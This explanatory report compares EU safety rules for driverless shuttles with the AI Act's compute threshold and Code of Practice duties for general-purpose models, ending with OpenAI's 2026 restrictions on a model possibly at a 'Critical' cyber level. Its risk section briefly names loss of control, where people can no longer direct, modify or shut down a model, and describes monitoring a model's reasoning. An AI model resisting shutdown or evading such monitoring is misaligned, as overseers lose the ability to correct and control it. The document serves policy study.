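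The saving depends on the camera and the scanner failing independently. If one in 50 of the camera's misses happens in fog so thick that the scanner misses too, both miss once in 50,000 encounters, 20 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore make the method depend on whether the system's architecture supports the assumption of independence.

All three approaches produce an estimate that depends on the maker's assumptions. The authority can check those assumptions and look for errors, but it cannot compare the estimate with a known death rate, because a new ADS does not have one yet.

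### Rules for particular situations

The regulation is much more specific about what an ADS must do in particular situations. If a vehicle cuts in front of the shuttle, for instance, a formula determines whether the shuttle must avoid a collision.

The formula uses the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Let v be the speed at which the shuttle closes in on the other vehicle, β its maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. The gap shrinks by vρ during the delay. The gradual build-up of braking force has about the same effect as a further delay of τ/2, so the gap shrinks by another vτ/2. It then shrinks by a further v²/(2β) while full braking removes the difference in speed.

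A time to collision of T seconds corresponds to a gap of vT. The shuttle can therefore avoid the collision if vT is at least v²/(2β) + vρ + vτ/2. Dividing by v gives the threshold in the Commission's draft:

T ≥ v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

For vehicles whose passengers all wear seat belts, the European Commission assumes that β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s, the threshold is 0.23 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.48 seconds. At 60 km/h it is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Both results match the regulation's table. For passengers who stand or wear no belt, the Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² and brakes that build up in 0.12 seconds. Each distance below is the threshold multiplied by the closing speed.

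| Closing speed | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead of a shuttle at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid it if its passengers are belted, but not if they are standing. Harder braking would protect the people in the car but could throw standing passengers to the floor. In comments on the draft, the public transport association UITP called full braking infeasible for public transport. The Netherlands raised the opposite concern, because shuttles in its trials had to cope with people stepping into the road at short notice. The draft had assumed braking at 2.4 m/s² for everyone, but the final regulation assumes 6 m/s² for pedestrians and cyclists, even if passengers are standing.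 At 30 km/h, this cuts the threshold from 1.90 to 0.85 seconds.

The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Other rules cover people who cross the road:

- At up to 60 km/h, the ADS has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h.
- If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the ADS must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A shuttle doing 30 km/h when a child runs out from behind a van may therefore hit the child at up to 10 km/h.

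Some of the rules are ethical. If harm to someone is unavoidable, the ADS must not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, and it must not put the lives of people inside the shuttle above those outside.

These figures bind the maker far more than the footnote does, but those in the scenario rules are best seen as strong defaults. A maker can deviate from the listed scenario parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, supports them with data from vehicles in service, and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

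### Tests on the track and the road

The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they fit the ODD, and cannot rely on simulation alone. It chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so the manufacturer cannot tune the shuttle to known test conditions. Dummy pedestrians cross the lane or swerve within it, cyclists ride across the shuttle's path as it turns right, and other vehicles cut in, sometimes too close for the shuttle to avoid a collision. The authority also simulates faults in individual units to see how the ADS reacts.

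One test checks that the shuttle does not brake too hard for a harmless object, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. An ADS that made an emergency stop for every branch would injure its passengers, although it would do well in the pedestrian tests.

An ADS has to detect wheelchair users, but the minimum collision tests name only pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and cars as moving road users. An ADS that recognises wheelchair users late could therefore pass every test, unless an examiner added one with a wheelchair user.

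Traffic rules are another weak spot, because the ADS has to obey the rules of every country where it operates. In the comments on the draft, the vehicle inspection association CITA asked how an authority was supposed to know another country's rules. A drafter replied that physical tests would show basic compliance and that the maker's validation would cover the rest, "mostly" through simulation. Under the final version, an annex to the certificate lists the countries and areas for which the maker has declared that the ADS complies with local rules.

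### After approval

Once the shuttle is in service, the maker has to report on three timescales. It must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any collision that happens while the ADS is engaged if someone needs medical help, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a certain threshold. Within a month, it must report problems it needs to remedy, such as the shuttle driving outside its ODD or failing to come to a safe stop. Every year, it must send the authority that granted the approval aggregated figures per hour or per kilometre and demonstrate that they are consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch.

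Reports of less serious events are more useful than a count of deaths because they accumulate much faster. Suppose the maker predicted one injury per 500,000 hours, and its thousand vehicles cause five injuries in their first million hours, which they complete in 100 days. The prediction was two, and chance alone would produce five or more only about 5% of the time. The authority would have good reason to ask questions, years before there were enough deaths to judge by.

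The authority can check the company's safety management system at any time. If it finds major failings and the company does not address them immediately, it must withdraw the certificate. Withdrawal or expiry of the certificate counts as a modification of the shuttle's approval, and the authority may withdraw the approval if the shuttle no longer meets its conditions. No death rate leads to automatic withdrawal of the approval, and a rate above 10^-7 per hour would be enough on its own only if the maker had adopted that figure and could not explain why the shuttle exceeded it.

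Continuing supervision is a large change for type-approval, which traditionally judged a finished product. The Japanese car industry association JAMA objected to this change in the draft, asking whether a duty to keep an ADS safe in new traffic scenarios amounted to a new framework of approval. In effect it does, with good reason, because the evidence before approval consists largely of estimates.

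### Whether "safety" and "risk" mean anything definite

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines rules on automated driving from the UN, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. It finds that neither the EU regulation nor UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, defines "safety" or "risk". The definition of unreasonable risk only establishes when a risk is too high. The AI Act does define risk.

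Nolte and colleagues' most serious criticism is that Germany's national rules are openly inconsistent. One provision forbids a driverless vehicle from endangering life and limb at all, which no vehicle can guarantee. Another accepts the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A developer could reasonably ask which applies. Nolte and colleagues consider the EU and UN rules consistent by comparison, because both treat safety throughout as the absence of unreasonable risk.

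The EU definition compares the ADS with a manually driven vehicle, whether or not it is driven carefully. The careful driver appears only in point 7.1.1, for the manufacturer to take into account. Nolte and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that the EU and UN definitions both compare the ADS with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The difference matters for the shuttle because an ADS that is better than the average driver may still be worse than a sober and attentive one.

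The lack of a definition of risk also makes it hard to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose the shuttle brakes so readily that it kills fewer people than a bus, but more of its standing passengers break a wrist. Whether the "overall level of risk" has increased depends on how many broken wrists count as much as one death, which the regulation does not specify. The Joint Research Centre's guidance, published a year before the criticism, only partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer focus its estimate of the remaining risk on one kind of harm, such as deaths, injuries or property damage. This makes the calculation possible, but a manufacturer that counted only deaths would not have to mention the broken wrists.

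### New rules and permits in 2026

In March 2026, the European Commission added stricter rules for automated valet parking. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including those the cut-in formula would previously have excused. Avoiding every collision is realistic at parking speeds, since a car doing 10 km/h can stop in little more than a metre. The authority now sets the pass/fail criteria for the parking tests.

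The maker still has some influence over what the tests show. It specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the examiners place that object on ramps and behind bends. If the maker specified a standing child, the basic tests would not show whether the car stops for a crawling one unless the authority added its own test.

In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production of driverless vehicles by July 2024. So far it has done so only for valet parking, helped by new UN rules on steering and braking in cars that a person can also drive. The shuttle remains under the limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. If its maker registered 1,500 vehicles at the start of every year and each drove 10 hours a day, the fleet would reach 30 million hours towards the end of the third year. The limit therefore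 keeps the number of people at risk low at first, while still allowing the maker to collect evidence.

UN Regulation No 185 on automated driving systems could open the market further if the Commission makes it part of EU type-approval. The March amendment already changed several definitions to bring EU law closer to the UN's work. The two sets of rules would still have to be compatible, especially on acceptance criteria, where the EU leaves much to the manufacturer.

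In Germany, the permits and trials reported in 2026 were mostly steps towards a service. German law already allows robotaxis in principle (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). But national permits are valid only on German roads and do not replace an EU type-approval. In August the KBA allowed the Chinese company Momenta to test "Level 4" vehicles throughout Germany, meaning they drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. According to *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026), Momenta was the first Chinese company to get such a permit. A test permit helps a company collect data for an application, but it does not establish that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

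A self-driving minibus also completed a test drive in Berlin with the inspection organisation TÜV. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* put possible use at 2028 or later and reported that hurdles remained before widespread introduction. Euronews' *Unternehmen stoßen auf Hürden beim Robotaxi-Start in Europa* (2026) also described obstacles to launching robotaxis in Europe.

Outsiders will find it hard to learn what authorities accept as safe enough. An approval certificate has to list the documents that are available on request, but Regulation 2022/1426 does not require anyone to publish those documents, refusals or in-service reports. Passengers on the shuttle might never know whether its maker won approval with a criterion of 10^-7, 10^-8 or something that is not a number.

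## Selecting models by the computing power used to train them

An approval authority can compare the shuttle with buses because people have counted deaths on buses for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for the harm a general-purpose AI model might do. The AI Act therefore identifies the models that need the closest attention mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer can calculate before anyone uses the model.

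### Two ways into the category

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it qualifies. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it applies these two criteria. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

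A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, without any decision by the Commission. But the Commission does not appear to have specified the tests for these capabilities yet. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, unless the developer shows otherwise. The only other trigger for notification that the Commission recognises so far applies to companies that modify someone else's model.

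When the Commission designates a model by decision, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks, and the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools
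- its reach, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. The criteria include reach because some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, gives biases as an example. A mediocre model that screens job applications for half of Europe's employers could do more damage through a small bias than a highly capable model with a thousand users.

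### Counting the operations

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

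A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. It would cross the threshold only after about 24 trillion tokens.

A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count when calculating its training compute. It can therefore have more parameters than the dense model and still be far below the threshold.

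| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Mixture of experts, 700 billion parameters | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

Two real models come close to the first two rows. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 7.9 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B.

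A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In its examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reaches 50% of it. On those assumptions, 16,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations after about 15 days and finish training the 400-billion-parameter model after 53 days.

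Either method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true value behind an estimate of 7.9 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, so a developer could honestly report a figure below the threshold for a model that is slightly above it.

### What goes into the total

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The Commission reads this as all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the production of synthetic data (training text that another model generates). The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to the staff's knowledge.

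Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 6 trillion tokens and keeps the best 2 trillion for training. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter and token needed for prediction, so it adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The discarded text counts too, because the developer needed it to select the rest. The smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold of 10^25.

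If the developer published all the synthetic text, the Commission would no longer count the computing power used to generate it, because nobody can reliably tell such text from other public text. The smaller model's total would then fall back to 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, although its capabilities would be the same. Few companies would give away valuable training data to avoid a notification, but the example shows how much the total depends on the rules for what to count.

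### What the number measures

The total counts the arithmetic steps that a company performed, or plans to perform, during training. The Act uses it as a proxy for capability, which is a reason to expect certain risks. Mishcon de Reya also reproduces a recital under which thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, but even a strong predictor of risk does not measure it.

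The threshold of 10^25 operations can't be compared with the indicative figure for driverless vehicles, 10^-7 fatalities per hour. The vehicle figure is a rate of harm during use, so a shuttle with twice the rate kills twice as many people in the same number of hours. A model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to the computation used to train it, and a model trained with twice as much may be no more dangerous if the developer wasted half of it.

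The consequences also differ. A shuttle that exceeds its maker's acceptance criterion has failed the test the maker chose for it. When a model's training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, its developer takes on extra duties, but the Act sets no amount of computation above which a company must not train or sell a model. The threshold is not a safety test that a model fails by exceeding it or passes by staying below it.

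### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before they start. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would usually have to notify the Commission before training begins. It must report its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later fine-tuning could push the model above it.

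Article 52 also lets the developer argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission then checks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

A company that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens in late 2026 would use 1.26 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just above the threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 in 2025, about 37 times as much. If the new model also scores far below the leading models on benchmarks, the company has a good case for exemption from the additional duties, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve. But it must meet those duties from when the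 model crosses the threshold until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the relevant facts then change substantially, it must notify the Commission again.

A developer could instead concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it poses no systemic risk anyway. The Commission allows this argument in principle but doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for it. A model that refuses to help with weapons still has systemic risk, and the refusals count as mitigation. It's hard to think of a leading general-purpose model that would pose no systemic risk without its safeguards, so developers will probably dispute that their models are among the most capable.

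Lawyers may still disagree about what the Commission must prove to classify a model as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but insufficient, because a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. Under Article 51, however, a model falls into the category if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, which suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough. The paper's reading has some support in the provider's right to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. In practice, the two readings differ mainly in whether the Commission must prove systemic risk or the provider must disprove it.

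The Commission can also designate models that fall below the computing threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes this for ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 operations to train. Protein design matters for biological risks, but the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and it normally expects such models to generate language, images or video. Its guidelines treat models built only for weather or physical systems as too narrow, and the same objection could apply to a model built for proteins.

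A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation under Annex XIII, if it has new reasons. Article 52 provides no such procedure for a model that entered the category through the presumption. A model that was among the best in 2024 and is ordinary now therefore has no obvious way to leave the category, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

### Why count computation at all

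Models could also be selected by testing what they can do, but test results arrive only after training, and developers can train for a known test. The number of operations is available earlier and is harder to dispute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, add that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the number without seeing trade secrets. More operations also cost more, so the rules fall on companies with money. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues conclude that computation is an imperfect measure but that the others available before release are worse.

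Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, had made much the same case with Leonie Koessler in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Sara Hooker published the best-known reply that year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on Hooker's paper, makes two separate objections, that factors other than computation affect capability and that factors other than capability affect risk. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in the matter, but both objections are correct. They are stronger objections to using the threshold to reach a verdict on a model than to using it to choose which models to examine.

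*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, however, that no regime has an independent technical way to verify reported totals of training compute or to find training runs that a company hasn't disclosed. The Commission would have to rely on documents. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the compute estimated from parameters and tokens with the compute estimated from hardware, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. If a company reported 9 × 10^24 operations but had rented 16,000 H100s for two months, the Commission would have good reason to ask how the company had used them.

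### Better methods, smaller models and longer thinking

Training methods keep improving, so the same capability takes less computation every year. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations one year takes 1.2 × 10^25 the next and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the threshold. In 2025 an official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons acknowledged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

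Whether this means the threshold should go down or up depends on its purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if it should catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, but it has to rise if it should catch the leading models, because leading developers also use the better methods and still spend more on computation. Erben and colleagues recommend the second purpose and suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. A dangerous capability doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out, but society may adapt to it. The Commission also gave this in 2024 as a reason the category may change.

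Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. The Commission doesn't count the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total. A company could use 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and distil much of its ability into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. If the company also sells the large model, it already has duties for that model. The gap is more serious when a different company does the distilling. In that case, only designation would bring the smaller model into the systemic-risk category.

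The hardest problem is the computation a model uses after training, when it answers users. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, "reasoning" models have produced long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Letting a model try a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer can also improve the result a lot, but the amount of training computation stays the same. Erben and colleagues accept that such methods have weakened the link between initial training and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes duties based on computation during use.

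A threshold for training computation can still cover many reasoning models, because developers often build them on large models. Epoch AI lists o1 and its successor o3 as probably above 10^25 floating-point operations for that reason, but considers the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably below. A threshold for the computation a model uses after release would also have problems, because that amount depends on the customer, can change with every question and isn't known beforehand. Capability tests are a more promising supplement, since they can include the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer.

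The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to the threshold on principle, as a significant shift away from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. A threshold based on a single measure does favour some technical designs over others, as the mixture of experts in the table shows. But a neutral rule would have to define dangerous capability directly, and the Commission hasn't yet found a way to do that.

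### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations and 22 more that might have been. The list doesn't count variants of the same model separately. It appears to stop around mid-2025, so the number is now certainly higher.

Many estimates of training computation are rough because developers often don't publish the details. Where necessary, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores. In a check against models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, above the threshold, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which side of the threshold a model is on, and depend on the developer's notification.

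If the threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues consider sensible. The Commission would then have to supervise many models no longer regarded as advanced.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published list and no publicly known case of the Commission accepting a rebuttal or designating a model below the threshold. The Commission may have accepted rebuttals privately, since Article 52 doesn't require it to publish each decision.

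### A review without a result

The Commission can change the threshold on its own, by a delegated act. Article 51 obliges it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but does not specify who decides when a change is necessary.

Pressure to revise the threshold began early. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the risks of AI, and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six external studies, which the European Commission (2025) expected to inform the Act's implementation. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, which the Commission could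 draw on to supplement the threshold.

In 2026, there were mixed signals about whether the Commission would soon update the threshold. An internal list of priorities from February postponed the criteria for designating models, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The headline of *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), about the same document, lists the threshold review among the priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* (European Commission) describes the threshold as "currently under review".

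The Digital Omnibus did not change the training-compute threshold, which is still 10^25 floating-point operations in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Raising the threshold tenfold would make the category much smaller. Among the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reach 10^26, though several models without one might too. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, is at about 2.1 × 10^25, so raising the threshold to just 3 × 10^25 would remove the presumption for it.

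## What a developer must do about systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model four duties beyond notifying the Commission:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it do something harmful.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, sale or use.
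- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The article does not specify how much risk may remain. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into ten commitments. The drafters had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

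### The framework

Suppose the developer signs the Code, notifies the Commission on 1 October and wants to release the model on 1 March. It must approve a Safety and Security Framework by 29 October, four weeks after the notification, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The framework describes how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks, how it will decide whether they are acceptable, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in that decision. It also has to include a forecast of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. If that model is forecast to be six months away, the company should probably start work on the safeguards now.

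The framework must also divide responsibility for risk within the company. One arrangement the Code accepts includes a senior manager who monitors the risks and does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this part of the Code, which it describes as especially in need of clarification.

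During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, for example each time the total computation used doubles. It must complete a full assessment before release.

### Four risks that every signatory must consider

The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Four of them are compulsory:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes it much easier to build or use such a weapon, or makes an attack much worse.
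- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues mention major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and risks to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The company has to consider such examples but may conclude that a particular risk isn't systemic, which it can't do for the four compulsory risks.

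For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang with little expertise that uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

### Estimating the risk

To find out how realistic the scenarios are, the company gathers background information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. It might let the model attack simulated corporate networks. For biological risks, it could run an uplift study, in which volunteers plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without.

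The testers have to try to bring out the model's full ability, because a determined criminal would. A model that fails to break into a network when given one simple request might succeed once someone has spent a week on better instructions and tools.

The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. This estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so "moderate" is enough, as is "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. Samwald and colleagues also give an example of a numerical estimate, which combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros but uses the letters X and Y instead of figures.

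After release, the company normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Independent evaluation matters because the company has a commercial interest in a low estimate of the risk and otherwise controls most of the evidence.

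### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires the company to "describe and justify" how it will determine whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers", which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

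Suppose the company builds 40 simulated networks and sets a tier for cyber offence at breaking into half of them without human help. The model breaks into 16, or 40%, but a careful company would still treat the tier as reached. It has to add a safety margin for the limits of its tests, for later improvements and for safeguards that might fail. If better tools raised its previous model's score by 12 percentage points in the months after release, the new model's 40% could become 52%. If the 40 networks are a fair sample, 16 successes are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

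When a model reaches a tier, the company usually needs the stronger safeguards its framework lists for that tier, but the release isn't automatically blocked. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

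The company chose the half, the 40 networks and the 12 points itself. Neither Commitment 4 nor the rest of the chapter sets a maximum probability of harm or a maximum number of deaths, although the chapter contains many other numbers, such as deadlines. The shuttle's maker also defines its own acceptance criteria, but the company has no example comparable to the shuttle maker's 10^-7 fatalities per hour.

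The company still isn't free to choose any tier it likes. Its framework has to be state of the art, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If its only cyber tier were the ability to shut down ten countries' power grids at once, current models might all fall below it, but the company would struggle to explain to the AI Office why everything below that tier was acceptable.

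AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* sees the main benefit as making a company decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it has a finished product and a launch date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance. Companies can still update their frameworks, however, which weakens the commitment. A company that moved its tier from half the networks to three quarters would have to record the change and its reasons in a changelog. The AI Office would see the unredacted version, but the public might see only a summary.

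### Safeguards, the model report and incidents

If the risk is too high, the company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, or give access only to customers it has checked. The safeguards have to withstand people who try to get around them.

The developer must also protect the model against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The protection must be good enough to stop, among others, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

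The company explains all this in a model report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present a poor test as a good one.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, 1 March in this example. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Unlike a shuttle, the model does not need approval before release. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

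When something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved:

| Consequence | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

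The company has more time to report a death than to report a stolen model, probably because a stolen model can cause further harm within days, while an investigator may need time to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Until the incident is resolved, an update is due at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

### How OpenAI handled its "Critical" tier

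OpenAI, a signatory, published unusually detailed information in 2026 about a model that crossed a tier. Its Preparedness Framework, which predates the Code, has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create unprecedented new ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition quantifies severity, but the tiers don't specify how likely the harm is.

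OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal. A company can test for both capabilities, although someone has to judge how many systems count as "many".

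On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It sensibly applied a safety margin and acted as if Astra had. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions and reasoning for signs of danger, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security rules.

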